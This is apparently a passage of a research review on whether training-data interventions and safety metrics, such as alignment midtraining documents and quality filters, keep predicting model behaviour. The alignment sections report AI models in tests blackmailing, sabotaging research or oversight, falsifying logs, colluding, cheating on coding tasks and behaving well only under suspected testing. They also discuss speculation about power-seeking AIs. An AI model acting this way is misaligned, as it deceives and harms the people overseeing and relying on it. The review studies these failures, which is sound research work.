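The unfiltered model's 45% is close to what a model would score by ignoring the content of the options, so it is weak evidence of a tendency to misbehave. Some of the improvement from adding aligned documents could come from the model learning to tell the options apart. Removing text about AI, which took out 9.3% of the pretraining data, also helped, but much less than adding aligned documents.

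Tice and colleagues tested the questions on GPT-5.2, a much stronger model from OpenAI. It chose the misaligned option less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. The questions therefore have clear answers, and the score depends heavily on which character the model is playing. But nearly all strong models would score close to zero in normal use, so the scores would hardly distinguish safe models from unsafe ones.

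### How much of the improvement survived

After identical post-training, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned option on 34% of Articles questions and the model with aligned documents on 9%. Both had a system prompt, a standing instruction at the start of a conversation, that told them to be helpful, honest and harmless. No such instruction preceded the base-model questions, so these figures aren't the best ones for calculating the retained effect. The closest match is the system prompt "You are an AI assistant," under which the rates were 41.0% and 12.4%. The base-model rates, to one decimal place, were 44.7% and 9.2%, so

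$$R = \frac{12.4 - 41.0}{9.2 - 44.7} = \frac{-28.6}{-35.5} \approx 0.81$$

The same calculation gives 0.87 on the Textbook questions. It would have given 0.68 on Articles if the helpful-honest-harmless prompt had been used for the finished models, partly because that prompt alone lowers the unfiltered model's rate by 7.5 points.

The retained effect of 0.81 is high compared with the results for toxicity and harmful completions, but the metric and the outcome here are the same set of questions, asked before and after post-training. The ratio therefore measures how well the test score persists, and a model could keep a good score without behaving better outside the test.

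Tice and colleagues also trained models that got the documents only during midtraining, or only in a final billion tokens of training after midtraining. This table compares each model with the unfiltered model on the Articles questions, using the matching prompts.

| Change to training data | Change in base-model rate | Change in finished-model rate | Retained effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned documents throughout | −35.5 | −28.6 | 0.81 |
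| Aligned documents in midtraining only | −38.7 | −20.8 | 0.54 |
| Aligned documents at the very end | −43.8 | −26.6 | 0.61 |
| Most text about AI removed | −13.8 | −9.6 | 0.70 |
| Misaligned documents throughout | +6.1 | −14.2 | −2.3 |
| Misaligned documents in midtraining only | +22.5 | +5.8 | 0.26 |
| Misaligned documents at the very end | +28.8 | +6.5 | 0.23 |

The model trained on misaligned documents throughout had a worse base score than the unfiltered model, but after post-training it scored better under all four system-prompt conditions. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make it easier for post-training to remove, as with toxic text. However, the models trained on misaligned documents late in training ended up worse than the unfiltered model, so any benefit depends on timing. The model exposed throughout also improved sharply at the start of midtraining,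 while misaligned documents were still appearing at the same rate, and the researchers can't explain why. They trained only one model of each kind, so another run might turn out differently.

The ranking of the models trained with aligned documents also changed after post-training, depending on when the documents were added. Adding them at the end gave the best base-model score, with 0.9% misaligned choices, compared with 9.2% for adding them throughout. After post-training, with no system prompt, the model with documents throughout did better, with 13.2% misaligned choices compared with 15.2%. This two-point gap is only slightly larger than its standard error of about 1.7 points, which covers differences between prompt wordings but not between training runs. With the helpful-honest-harmless prompt, the gap shrank to 0.1 points. A developer who chose by the base score would have lost little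 here and used about a tenth as many documents.

Choosing the midtraining model for its base score would have been a worse mistake. Its base score was also better than that of the model with documents throughout (6.0% against 9.2%), but the finished model's rate with no system prompt was 24.2%, eleven points worse than the rate for the model with documents throughout.

The base score predicts large differences between post-trained models well but small ones poorly. Across all eleven models that Tice and colleagues scored both before and after post-training, the correlation between the two rates is 0.93 under the matching prompts. Among the six trained on aligned documents, it is about −0.1. The narrow range of scores may explain part of the drop, and six models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation. Still, the six models' rates after post-training ranged from 10.6% to 20.2%, and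 their base scores were not useful for predicting which would be high. Once a developer has found a kind of document that works, the metric may be of little use for refining it.

Olmo 2 and Olmo 3, open models of similar size trained without these documents, scored 13.0% and 13.6% with the "AI assistant" prompt, almost the same as the 12.4% of the model trained with aligned documents. Both are considerably more capable than that model, and Olmo 3 had more extensive post-training. Better ordinary training can apparently lead to about the same score, and the documents might add less to a model that already does well.

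### Other measures of the same models

On a separate personality questionnaire, the base model trained with aligned documents scored lower on Machiavellianism and psychopathy than the unfiltered one. Post-training removed most of the difference. This questionnaire is a fairer test of broad change than the original questions because nobody wrote the documents with it in mind, although it too is multiple-choice.

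The researchers then fine-tuned the finished models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. Narrow training like this can make a model behave badly on unrelated topics, which is called emergent misalignment. This happened in all of the models, and the aligned documents did not consistently protect against it. The misaligned models also scored much worse on the two-choice test. This supports the test as a measure, since it detected misbehavior that had nothing to do with the documents.

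The scores were more stable under harmless further training. After another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice and programming exercises, the models' misalignment rates were roughly the same as after post-training. An early draft reported that such training undid much of the benefit of post-training in some models, but the researchers withdrew that finding after a larger test.

### What the held-out questions rule out

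Misaligned choices in the base model fell by almost as much on the held-out Textbook questions (33.7 points) as on the Articles questions (35.5 points). Simple memorization is therefore an unlikely explanation, because memorizing good answers to particular scenarios would have helped only with the Articles questions.

Results on the held-out questions are weaker evidence that the model learned to behave better in general, because a single model wrote both sets of questions from the same kind of source, in the same format and with the same kind of temptation. The wording may also reveal the answer. In many of the examples that Tice and colleagues print, the aligned option includes a drawback introduced by a phrase such as "even though," while the misaligned option includes an excuse beginning with "since" or "as." The documents explain why an AI rejected the alternative, so a model could learn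 from them to associate such phrases with one choice or the other. Rewriting the options to swap these phrases would be an easy way to test this. A stronger safeguard would be to hold out questions written by another author in another format, such as tasks in which the model has to act.

An experiment with fiction gives another reason for doubt. The researchers midtrained models on rewritten public-domain novels, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion, and on 28,872 new stories about a virtuous character with an invented name. Both kinds of fiction were much less effective than the documents written from the test. If any portrayal of good AIs improved behavior, these stories should have helped more.

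Fiction produced weak results, which a reader of an early draft took as a sign that much of the main effect came from the documents' similarity to the test questions. One of the researchers replied that novels are mostly plot and scenery, with perhaps a twentieth as many direct descriptions of how the AI should behave as the other documents. The published paper keeps this explanation but concedes that similarity to the test may be the main reason for the difference. A fair comparison would use documents as dense with descriptions of AI behavior, but written by people or models that had never seen the questions.

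### The same documents in a larger model

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a test of these documents in a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. The researchers trained one copy of a pretrained model on 230,000 aligned documents (about 340 million tokens) and another on the same number of misaligned documents. A third copy got neither. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on math, coding and question answering, which taught them to reason before answering. The researchers left out safety training so that it wouldn't obscure the effect of the documents.

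On the original two-choice questions, the finished models ranked as expected, with the aligned-document model best and the misaligned-document model worst. The differences were smaller than in the original experiment, and even smaller on the Textbook questions. All three models did much better overall than the earlier models.

The order did not hold on seven tests in chat form, which included tests of compliance with OpenAI's published rules, deception in conversations taken from real ChatGPT use, and willingness to sabotage oversight. The two models with added documents performed about equally well on five of them. The aligned-document model did better on a blackmail scenario, and the misaligned-document model did better on a test of concern for human well-being. On all seven, both did at least as well as the model with no added documents.

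The researchers also gave the models tasks in which they had to act, including chances to break rules secretly and coding problems they could solve only by cheating. The aligned-document model did best on tests of collusion and log falsification, but worst on a test that involved checking long documents. On average, the three models did not differ significantly.

On the behavior that matters more in use, the misaligned documents did nearly as well as the aligned ones, although a developer relying on the two-choice test would have expected the aligned documents to be clearly better. OpenAI gives no scores from before post-training, so nobody can calculate how much of the effect was retained, but the difference between the two kinds of document mostly did not carry over.

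### Why the difference didn't carry over

The simplest explanation is narrow generalization. The model may have learned how AIs behave in stories about AI safety without applying it to a coding problem. That would explain why the difference was clearest on the questions that inspired the documents, smaller on the held-out ones, and absent on average in the practical tasks. This would be causal Goodhart, because the documents would have changed something that affects the test score and little else. Documents written from a test seem especially likely to have such a narrow effect.

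Alternatively, any text about alignment may make the topic more prominent in the model's later reasoning, however the AIs in the text behave. That would explain why both kinds of document seemed to help in chat. It would also be a Goodhart effect, because the misaligned documents would worsen the test score without worsening behavior. A developer who chose documents by the score would then reject some that were harmless or even useful.

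Reinforcement learning may also have pushed all three models toward the same behavior. OpenAI found that, outside the original test, it had a larger effect than the documents. Reinforcement learning would erase differences between base models no matter how they arose, so this wouldn't be a Goodhart effect. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the same reinforcement learning left a clear difference on the original questions.

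The dose was modest, about one-sixteenth of the roughly 5.5 billion tokens that Tice and colleagues used to train a model on aligned documents throughout training. But their late-insertion models used about 500 million tokens and still changed a lot. A small dose is a limit of the experiment and has nothing to do with Goodhart's law, though this dose was large enough to affect the test score. If a larger dose also changed practical behavior, that would only show that the metric responds to a smaller dose than behavior does.

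The missing safety training makes the result harder to apply to commercial models. Such training might build on what the models learned from the documents, or make all three models equally safe. Either outcome would change the retained effect without being a Goodhart effect.

Finally, many of the documents describe AIs under observation or in experiments, and may have taught the models to recognize tests. If a model behaves well only when it suspects a test, its score would be a poor predictor of its behavior in use. That would be a Goodhart effect, and it would be troubling because it could also affect the chat and practical tests. It might explain why both kinds of document improved some chat scores, but not why the difference between the two kinds disappeared.

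Narrow generalization fits the results best, but the experiment can't rule out that the two-choice score never predicted practical behavior. Distinguishing these explanations would require documents that improve the score by the same amount but aren't based on the test. If those documents improved practical behavior and the test-based ones didn't, the problem would be writing documents from the test.

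### A clearer case in chat training

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) ran a comparison of this kind at Anthropic, but in chat fine-tuning rather than pretraining. They wanted to stop the company's models from misbehaving in honeypots, which are staged situations where an AI can reach its goal by doing something unethical. In their three honeypots, the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

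Researchers first generated tens of thousands of situations similar to those in an alignment test, then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI resisted the temptation to misbehave. The average rate of misbehavior fell only from 22% to 15%. Training on transcripts in which the AI also reasoned about its values lowered the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of these transcripts lowered it to about 1%.

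They then tried conversations in which the AI advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma. These look much less like the honeypots, because the AI faces no temptation and takes no action. Three million tokens of them worked as well on the honeypots as 85 million tokens of imitation honeypots. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated assessment. Kutasov and colleagues report that training on imitation honeypots lowered the honeypot score without reducing misbehavior on held-out measures of this kind.

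Two datasets gave nearly the same result on one test, but the one that resembled the test helped less elsewhere. This shows fairly directly that the meaning of a score depends on how the developer improved it. The same thing happened in a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on imitation honeypots. It almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. The two models differ in other ways too, so the controlled comparison of the datasets is better evidence. In either case, the developer can also no longer use the test to detect the problem, because the score is always good.

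### Documents written without the test

The same research gives the strongest evidence that documents can improve behavior beyond the situations they describe. Kutasov and colleagues trained base models on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how its AI should think and behave, and on stories about admirable AIs. Many of the stories described ordinary difficult conversations, and none were about blackmail or similar temptations. Training on both the documents and the stories lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, models trained on constitution documents kept their advantage through reinforcement learning.

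Unlike OpenAI's documents, these discussed principles instead of retelling test scenarios, and the reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behavior, whereas OpenAI's rewarded success at math and coding. The stories' success also conflicts with the weak results for fiction in the smaller models. Larger models may be better at applying a story's lesson to new situations, or these stories may have worked because they narrate the AI's reasoning. Anthropic's researchers compared many versions of their data, and choosing the ones that did best on honeypots is a mild form of selection on the test. That could exaggerate the improvement, but probably not enough to explain a drop of 46 points.

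*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) reports that similar documents can change what a model learns from later fine-tuning. The researchers trained models on documents discussing a written specification of how the model should behave. Two models given the same fine-tuning could then adopt different values, depending on which specification the documents discussed.

In June 2026, Google DeepMind researchers described applying a similar method to Gemini 3 Flash, a commercial model. They chose four safety tests that differed from the training data, including one in which another AI pressures the model over five turns of conversation, adapting its approach as it goes. Midtraining on documents about Gemini's good traits improved results on most of the tests. The researchers needed many weeks to get any positive result, partly because midtraining often damaged the model's other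 abilities.

They also found that one metric improved before behavior reliably did. When asked to list important values, their first midtrained models named more of the intended traits than before, but didn't reliably show those traits in conversation. A model that had lost the ability to use tools sometimes gave a made-up reason for not using them. This could look like a principled refusal, so a safety score can improve because the model has become less capable.

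### Starting early, and matching the post-training

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, added short first-person comments to about 10% of existing pretraining documents instead of writing new documents. In the comments, an assistant reflects on the text in light of a constitution. Some models trained on the comments from the start of pretraining and others only in its last stage. The comments and the post-training were the same for both groups.

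Their main test of general behavior used two-choice moral dilemmas written by other researchers, and none of the comments targeted those dilemmas. In 3-billion-parameter models trained on 500 billion tokens, adding comments from the start of training lowered the rate of risky choices by about 18 percentage points compared with ordinary pretraining. Adding them late in training brought no improvement. In smaller models trained on a fifth as much text, the advantage of early comments over ordinary pretraining was only about two points, so a developer who first tried the method at this scale might have dropped it.

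The advantage of starting early is much clearer here than in the experiment by Tice and colleagues, where documents added at the end did almost as well. One reason could be that their late documents closely matched the test, while the comments had to influence behavior in situations they never described. Late training may be enough to teach a model the expected answers on a test, but not enough to change its values more widely. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to settle this.

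The benefit on the dilemmas also depended on the post-training answers resembling the comments in style and values. It largely disappeared when Minder and colleagues used ordinary answers to the same prompts. They call this link between the assistant and the character from pretraining "persona binding." The same base model could therefore have a high retained effect with one set of answers and almost none with another. OpenAI didn't try to match its post-training answers to its documents in this way, which may partly explain why the documents had so little effect. Minder and colleagues haven't yet tested whether the benefit survives reinforcement learning.

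### How little it takes to undo the effect

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, looked for conditions under which such documents stop working. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages, either by following a charter of fairness rules or by choosing the cheapest crew. They trained a model of about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens about AIs that follow the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which both approaches lead to the same choice.

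When the two approaches later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning after replacing 164 examples, 2% of the total, with ones in which the AI picks the cheapest crew instead of the one the charter calls for. The resulting model followed the charter only 13% of the time. Yet in conversation, the two models showed similar knowledge of the charter and were about equally likely to state a preference for following rules over making money.

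Real post-training data probably contain many examples that conflict slightly with a developer's stated principles. If so, a base model could score well, go through post-training that nobody regards as harmful, and lose most of the intended behavior. Asking the model about its values would not reveal the change.

The effect also depended on the type of later training. In another model, documents about the charter raised charter-following by 34 points after supervised fine-tuning, but by only 8 points after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. A version that reasoned in writing sometimes quoted the charter and then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

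Baines and colleagues also tested rules that appeared in the documents but not in the fine-tuning demonstrations. The documents raised compliance with these rules from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter model. Compliance rose less when the researchers removed worked examples of the rules from the documents and left only descriptions, so some of the apparent learning from principles may be learning from examples. Most conditions had a single training run, though the larger effects are unlikely to be noise. Assigning crews is also far simpler than most ethical decisions.

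### Whether the method could backfire

One reader of the early draft by Tice and colleagues argued that training on documents about well-behaved AIs might hide the first signs of misalignment without removing the cause. On this view, today's models misbehave mostly because they imitate odd parts of their training data, which better documents can fix. A much more capable AI might seek power because power is useful for almost any goal, and stories about good AIs wouldn't change that. If the critic is right, the safety metric would stop measuring the main danger at the point when its scores were best.

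Another critic, writing after Anthropic published its results, argued that advanced models may recognize the documents as artificial. A model that realizes its makers invented a large number of documents to shape its beliefs might come to distrust them, and stories about rebels who escape an illusion would give it a character to imitate. A base-model metric would be particularly bad at detecting this problem, because a base model has no settled character and little awareness of its own training. It could score well, and the distrust would appear only later.

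Defenders replied that nobody has evidence that the documents cause resentment, and that ordinary post-training seems at least as likely to cause it. They also cited research in which a document's apparent reliability made little difference to whether a model believed it. The critic answered that this research used about 20 million tokens, compared with about 11 billion in the alignment documents, and that more capable models may react differently. Another participant thought that a model would need to remember the documents in detail before it could resent them, and that by then the documents would already have given post-training a good starting point.

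Both sides supported telling the model that the stories are synthetic and what they are for. The defenders expected this disclosure to have little effect on how well the documents work. Developers could check by training two models on the same documents, one with the disclosure and one without, and comparing their behavior after post-training.

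## Selecting data by quality scores and predicted benchmark performance

Researchers have tested choosing training data by a proxy far more thoroughly for capability than for safety. They have scored billions of web pages for "quality", trained models on the best-scoring ones, and measured how well those models answer questions, complete passages or write code. These studies bear on safety metrics only by analogy, and nearly all of them test only base models, so they don't show what post-training would do. But they include kinds of experiments that safety research mostly lacks, in which researchers vary the strength of the filter, vary the size of the model, or choose data using a correlation across public models.

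### A quality filter that became too strict

To train GPT-3, OpenAI discarded about 98.7% of its pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, using a classifier to select pages similar to those people link to on Reddit. Many developers assumed that stricter filtering gave better data. Gao (2021) tested this assumption with a similar classifier in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*.

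The experiment used six filter settings, which discarded from 41% to 93% of documents. For each setting, Gao filtered as much of Common Crawl as needed to produce 40 GB of text, so the training sets were all the same size. Gao trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on these sets and tested them on 13 tasks. As the filter became stricter, average accuracy rose at first and then fell. Some tasks were too noisy to show a trend, but most of the others followed the same pattern, and the model trained on the most strictly filtered data was almost never the best. The best setting varied by task.

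Gao suggests that this was regressional Goodhart, which comes from error in the proxy. Independent normal noise can't explain the fall, though heavy-tailed errors could. But Gao describes a different mechanism, in which the classifier is consistently biased toward text with the superficial features of its reference set.

A second experiment tested for this bias. If the classifier recognized good writing in general, stricter filtering should have increased the share of text resembling published books, since low-quality pages don't resemble books. Instead, the share stayed about the same until the filter was discarding roughly 60% of documents, then dropped sharply. The share of text resembling medical abstracts dropped earlier. Scores on LAMBADA, a test that uses passages from novels, began to fall after the share of book-like text did, and scores on a medical question test fell shortly after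 the share of medical text. This order is consistent with the filter removing whole kinds of text that the tests required. Adding books and abstracts back to the strictly filtered data would have tested that explanation directly.

This looks more like extremal Goodhart than regressional Goodhart. Under a mild filter, pages that resemble Reddit-linked ones are probably also more readable and informative. Under a strict filter, most unreadable pages are already gone, so the score mainly distinguishes between kinds of readable pages.

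A filter scores documents one at a time, but the value of a document depends on what else is in the collection. The thousand highest-scoring pages may all contain much the same information, so a developer who kept only the top few percent could end up with a poor training set even if the scores perfectly measured how useful each page would be on its own. The same could happen with safety scores. For example, a strict toxicity filter might keep many pleasant product descriptions and almost no arguments between people.

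### What a quality classifier selects

Classifiers like this are now a standard part of pretraining. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune et al., 2026) investigates why they work. The developer starts with a small reference set of good text, such as answers written for an AI assistant. The developer converts these documents and a sample of web pages into vectors, then trains a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart. The classifier scores every web page by how likely it is to belong to the reference set, and the developer keeps the top fraction.

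Let $p_{HQ}(x)$ be the probability of document $x$ in the high-quality reference set, and $p_{LQ}(x)$ its probability in the web collection. An ideal classifier trained on equal numbers of each would give the score

$$s(x) = \frac{p_{HQ}(x)}{p_{HQ}(x)+p_{LQ}(x)}$$

This score increases with the ratio $r(x) = p_{HQ}(x)/p_{LQ}(x)$, so a page scores high if it is much more typical of the reference set than of the web. Suppose encyclopedia-style articles make up 10% of the reference set and 5% of the web, while step-by-step explanations make up 2% and 0.1%. The articles score 0.67 and the explanations 0.95, even though the articles are five times as common in the reference set.

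If the developer keeps pages with a ratio of at least $\tau$, the distribution of the kept pages is

$$p_{\text{kept}}(x) = w(x)\,p_{HQ}(x), \qquad w(x) \propto \frac{\mathbf{1}[r(x)\ge\tau]}{r(x)}$$

The filter therefore excludes kinds of reference text that are common enough on the web to fall below the cutoff. It keeps the kinds above the cutoff in the same relative proportions as on the web.

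Nait Saada and colleagues trained 350-million-parameter models on data filtered with five different reference sets. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a test of school science questions, generally rose as the filter became stricter, though it dipped at the strictest setting when the reference set was mathematical text. If the filter worked by finding text like the reference set, the models should also have become better at predicting that set. But for four of the five sets, loss on the reference set fell at first and then rose as the filter became stricter. For two of those four, strict filtering left the model worse at predicting the reference set than a model trained on unfiltered web text. When the reference set was ARC-Easy questions, accuracy and loss both kept improving.

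To see where the loss came from, the researchers divided one reference set, KnowledgePile, into ten groups by classifier score. As the filter became stricter, loss kept falling on the top group and rose sharply on the bottom one. The top group was also closest to the ARC-Easy questions. Fine-tuning a larger model on that group improved ARC-Easy accuracy, while fine-tuning on the whole set did not. So the classifier happened to give low scores to the parts of the reference set that were least useful for the benchmark.

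A developer who believed the usual explanation, that the classifier helps by selecting pages similar to its reference set, could easily make the data worse. A method called CRISP samples web pages to match the reference set as a whole. When the reference set was OpenOrca, a collection of AI-written answers, CRISP gave lower loss on the reference text than the classifier did, but also lower benchmark accuracy. The classifier was therefore useful for some other reason, and matching the reference set more closely removed some of the benefit. Similarly, a toxicity filter could help mostly by removing spam and badly formatted pages, in which case a more precise filter that removed only toxic pages might help less.

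Nait Saada and colleagues also report that filtered web text can beat the reference set itself, even when reference text is plentiful. They used OpenOrca to select the top 20% of web pages, which became a large new reference set. A model trained directly on this set reached 50.1% accuracy. They then trained a second classifier on it, kept the top 1% of web pages, and got 53.8%. However, the new reference set was itself filtered web text, so the comparison shows that a second, stricter round of filtering helped. It gives little evidence on whether filtered web pages would beat an equally large collection of carefully written answers.

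The classifiers also learned irrelevant features, such as length. OpenOrca documents are shorter than typical web pages, and the classifier gave short pages higher scores. Changing the lengths of the OpenOrca documents used for training didn't fix this. The bias stopped only when the researchers matched the length of the web pages to OpenOrca's. A safety developer could check for similar problems by comparing the length, format and topic of the pages a filter keeps with those it discards.

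The researchers also tested whether the score measures quality in general. If one collection is cleaner than another, training on it might give better predictions even on the dirtier text, because clean text is easier to learn from. This was mostly true when they made text dirtier by shuffling its words, but not when they grouped text by the classifier's scores. Models trained on pages with middling scores predicted the top-scoring 5% better than models trained on that 5% did, perhaps because the middling pages were more varied.

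### A filter that helps small models can hold back large ones

The best filter may also depend on how much computation a developer has. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, compared datasets by the best model each could produce at any cost. For a dataset $D$, they define its value as

$$\mathcal{L}^*(D) = \min_{M,N}\ \ell\big(\mathcal{A}(D,M,N)\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the training procedure, $M$ the number of parameters, $N$ the number of training steps and $\ell$ the loss on separate test text. They applied five common filters to 670 million tokens of Common Crawl.

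| Filter | Tokens kept |
|---|---|
| Pages with at least two common English words | 50.4% |
| Pages without much repetition | 45.3% |
| English pages | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb, which combines these and similar rules | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline, which adds deduplication and a quality classifier to RefinedWeb | 2.1% |

They trained models of several sizes on each version for increasing lengths of time, repeating the text as needed. They tested the models on text from three cleaner collections, including one of educational web pages, which should if anything have favored filtered data. At 15 million parameters, models trained on four of the five filtered versions did better than those trained on the unfiltered text, and seemed likely to stay ahead however long training continued. At 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered text gave better results than all five filtered versions once training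 was long enough. As total computation increased, the unfiltered text went from the worst dataset to the best. Benchmark scores were noisier but showed roughly the same trends.

Part of the explanation is that filtering leaves less to learn from. DCLM-Baseline kept about 14 million tokens of this collection, which a long training run repeats thousands of times. The researchers therefore tested DCLM-Baseline with 100 million tokens, more than RefinedWeb had kept, but a large enough model trained for long enough still did better on the unfiltered text. They also found that large models can learn from very poor text. When they added web pages with the words in random order, a 330-million-parameter model eventually did better than without them, except at the largest amount, eight times the original data. That run was still improving when they stopped it.

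These are small collections, and the advantage takes longer to appear in larger ones. For a model with a billion parameters, the unfiltered text overtook RefinedWeb after about one pass through 670 million tokens, three passes through 2 billion and ten passes through 10 billion. For an 80-million-parameter model, it never overtook RefinedWeb with the largest collection. Extrapolating to all 240 trillion tokens in their source, Mohri and colleagues estimate that unfiltered text would overtake filtered text at about $10^{30}$ operations, some 2,000 times the figure they give for the largest training runs. Developers with less computation still have good reason to filter. But those who choose a filter by testing it on small models, as most do, could end up with one that is too strict for the final model.

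The researchers also describe a case in which filtering should help at any scale, which matters more for safety. Suppose that a model answers a question by a weighted vote among similar training documents, and a share $q$ of the votes are right. A filter keeps a fraction $f_{\text{right}}$ of the documents with the right answer and $f_{\text{wrong}}$ of those with a wrong one. The resulting reduction in the model's loss on the question is

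$$-\ln\left(q + (1-q)\,\frac{f_{\text{wrong}}}{f_{\text{right}}}\right)$$

If 90% of the documents already support the right answer, even a perfect filter reduces the loss by only 0.11. A filter that keeps wrong documents twice as often as right ones increases the loss by 0.10. In the four academic subjects checked, Common Crawl pages that supported the right answer outnumbered those that contradicted it by more than ten to one, so filtering could reduce the loss only slightly.

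Safety may be different because, when the right answer to a dangerous request is a refusal, most similar web pages probably don't contain one, and $q$ could be small. Filtering would then help much more, but only if enough pages with good responses remain. In the experiment by Maini and colleagues, filtering alone made harmful answers slightly more common, and adding refusals produced the improvement. This result fits the formula, although Mohri and colleagues studied factual questions and did no post-training.

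### Choosing data from correlations across public models

The best evidence that an observed correlation can still hold when it is used to select training data comes from *Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations* (Thrush, Potts and Hashimoto, 2024). They looked for correlations across 90 public language models and used them to choose training data. They then trained new models to test whether the correlations were a good basis for that choice.

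For each public model, they measured its error on a benchmark and its loss on text from 9,841 websites. If models that predict a certain website well also tend to do well on the benchmark, they assumed that text from that site would be useful for training. With $y_k$ as the benchmark error of model $k$ and $x_{k,j}$ as its loss on website $j$, the site's score is

$$\gamma_j = \sum_{k\neq l} \mathrm{sign}(y_k-y_l)\,\big(\mathrm{rank}_j(x_{k,j})-\mathrm{rank}_j(x_{l,j})\big)$$

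A site's score increases for each pair of models in which the one with the higher benchmark error also has the higher loss on that site. Using ranks keeps a few models with extreme losses from dominating the score. The researchers took all the text from the highest-scoring sites, working down the list until they had enough, then trained a classifier on these choices to select individual pages.

Thrush and colleagues acknowledge that correlations alone don't show how new training data will change a model. They therefore assume that benchmark error rises with a weighted sum of a model's losses on the different websites. If a developer samples text from each website in proportion to its weight, the training loss becomes that weighted sum, which ordinary training reduces. The argument is sound if the relation among the 90 models also holds for a new model trained on selected data. Goodhart's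 law gives reason to doubt this assumption, so the experiments matter more than the proof.

They first trained models of 160 million parameters on 3.2 billion tokens, selecting data for each of eight benchmarks in turn. Their method had an average rank of 1.75 across the benchmarks, where 1 is best, compared with 3.75 for random selection. Only a hand-designed quality classifier combined with a language filter chosen for each benchmark did better, at 1.375. Most of the public models were 10 to 100 times larger than the new ones, so the correlation also held for much smaller models.

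They then publicly committed to a larger test on data they had not yet used for training, covering 22 benchmarks and models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. Their method beat the best existing filter on raw web text, and its lead grew with model size, but it brought no benefit on text that others had already filtered heavily. The scores were an early sign of this, because they varied so little in the filtered text that the method had little left to choose between. They ranged from 0.23 to 0.33 there, with most above 0.29, compared with −0.07 to 0.32 in the raw text.

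This result shows that a correlation can hold after someone acts on it, but it is limited evidence about safety metrics. The new models were tested on the same benchmarks that had guided the selection, so the experiment doesn't show that the data improved anything else. In the smaller experiments, a model usually did best on the benchmark its data had been chosen for. The method also predicted performance less well for public models trained on unusual data, such as code or text written by GPT-4, and a strong data intervention would produce a similarly unusual model.

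Loss on a large variety of websites may also be harder to improve superficially than a safety score. A model has to learn a good deal about a page's content to predict it well, and much of that knowledge is useful elsewhere, but it can lower its toxicity score just by avoiding certain words. If this is why the correlation held, a similarly broad safety metric would be more likely to keep predicting behavior after training data are selected to improve it.

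The ten selected websites that correlated best with ARC-Easy included two eye clinics, a children's hospital and an animal hospital, which nobody would have picked by hand. A filter can evidently work even when there is no plausible explanation for why it does, just as the quality classifier worked even though the explanation given for it was wrong.

### Estimating what each document does to the model

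Another way to avoid relying on a correlation is to estimate how each piece of training text changes the model. Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry (2024), in *DsDm*, did this with C4, the cleaned web text used in several of the toxicity experiments. They divided it into about 217 million pieces and used four small models to estimate an effect $\theta_i$ for each piece $i$, the change in a test's loss from including it in training. The predicted loss for a training set $S$ is then

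$$\hat{\mathcal{L}}(S) = \sum_{i\in S}\theta_i$$

so the best set of a given size consists of the pieces with the lowest $\theta_i$. This assumes that a piece of text has the same effect whatever else is in the training data, which can't be strictly true. It is a better guide than resemblance all the same. Small models trained on the selected text did as well on the targeted tests as a model trained on random text with ten times the computation.

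The selected text often looked nothing like the test. For SQuAD, a test made up of questions about Wikipedia passages, the method selected advertisements containing a question and dictionary entries. For two other tests, much of the selected text seemed to be nonsense. Filters that selected text resembling the tests often did no better than random selection.

The researchers then chose data for three tests at once, covering reading, general knowledge and passage completion, and evaluated larger models on 15 other benchmarks. Averaging their published scores by category gives this comparison:

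| Benchmarks (three in each category) | Random data, 1.3 billion parameters | Selected data, 1.3 billion parameters | Random data, 1.8 billion parameters, twice the computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 54.8 | 54.4 | 56.4 |
| Language understanding | 61.2 | 60.5 | 63.1 |
| Reading comprehension | 27.1 | 33.0 | 29.3 |
| Symbolic problems | 9.0 | 9.4 | 7.2 |
| World knowledge | 29.7 | 34.3 | 35.4 |
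| All 15 | 36.3 | 38.3 | 38.3 |

Choosing the data improved overall performance as much as doubling the computation. Almost all of the gain was in reading and knowledge, the categories closest to two of the three targeted tests, and the other categories hardly changed. When the researchers targeted passage completion alone, however, world knowledge fell below the level from random data.

Engstrom and colleagues suggest using the same approach to align models during pretraining. It would address one weakness of ordinary safety filters, that a document's toxicity may be a poor guide to its effect on the model. But the developer would still need a test for the method to target. If that test were a base-model safety metric, the method would find the documents that improve the metric most efficiently, including any that improve it without making the finished model safer.

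### Matching the data to the benchmarks

Mizrahi, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, selected data to improve performance on some benchmarks and then measured performance on others. For each benchmark question, they ranked a sample of 10 million web documents by similarity to the question. They scored each document by its best rank across all questions. They then trained a simple classifier to predict which documents scored in the top 10% and used it to filter the whole collection.

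They trained more than 500 models. When they selected data to target ten common benchmarks, models needed only 35% to 55% as much computation to match the benchmark results of models trained on data from strong existing filters. They used practice questions rather than test questions for the targeting, and removing web pages that overlapped with the tests made almost no difference. So the models probably improved by learning the relevant skills and knowledge rather than by seeing the answers.

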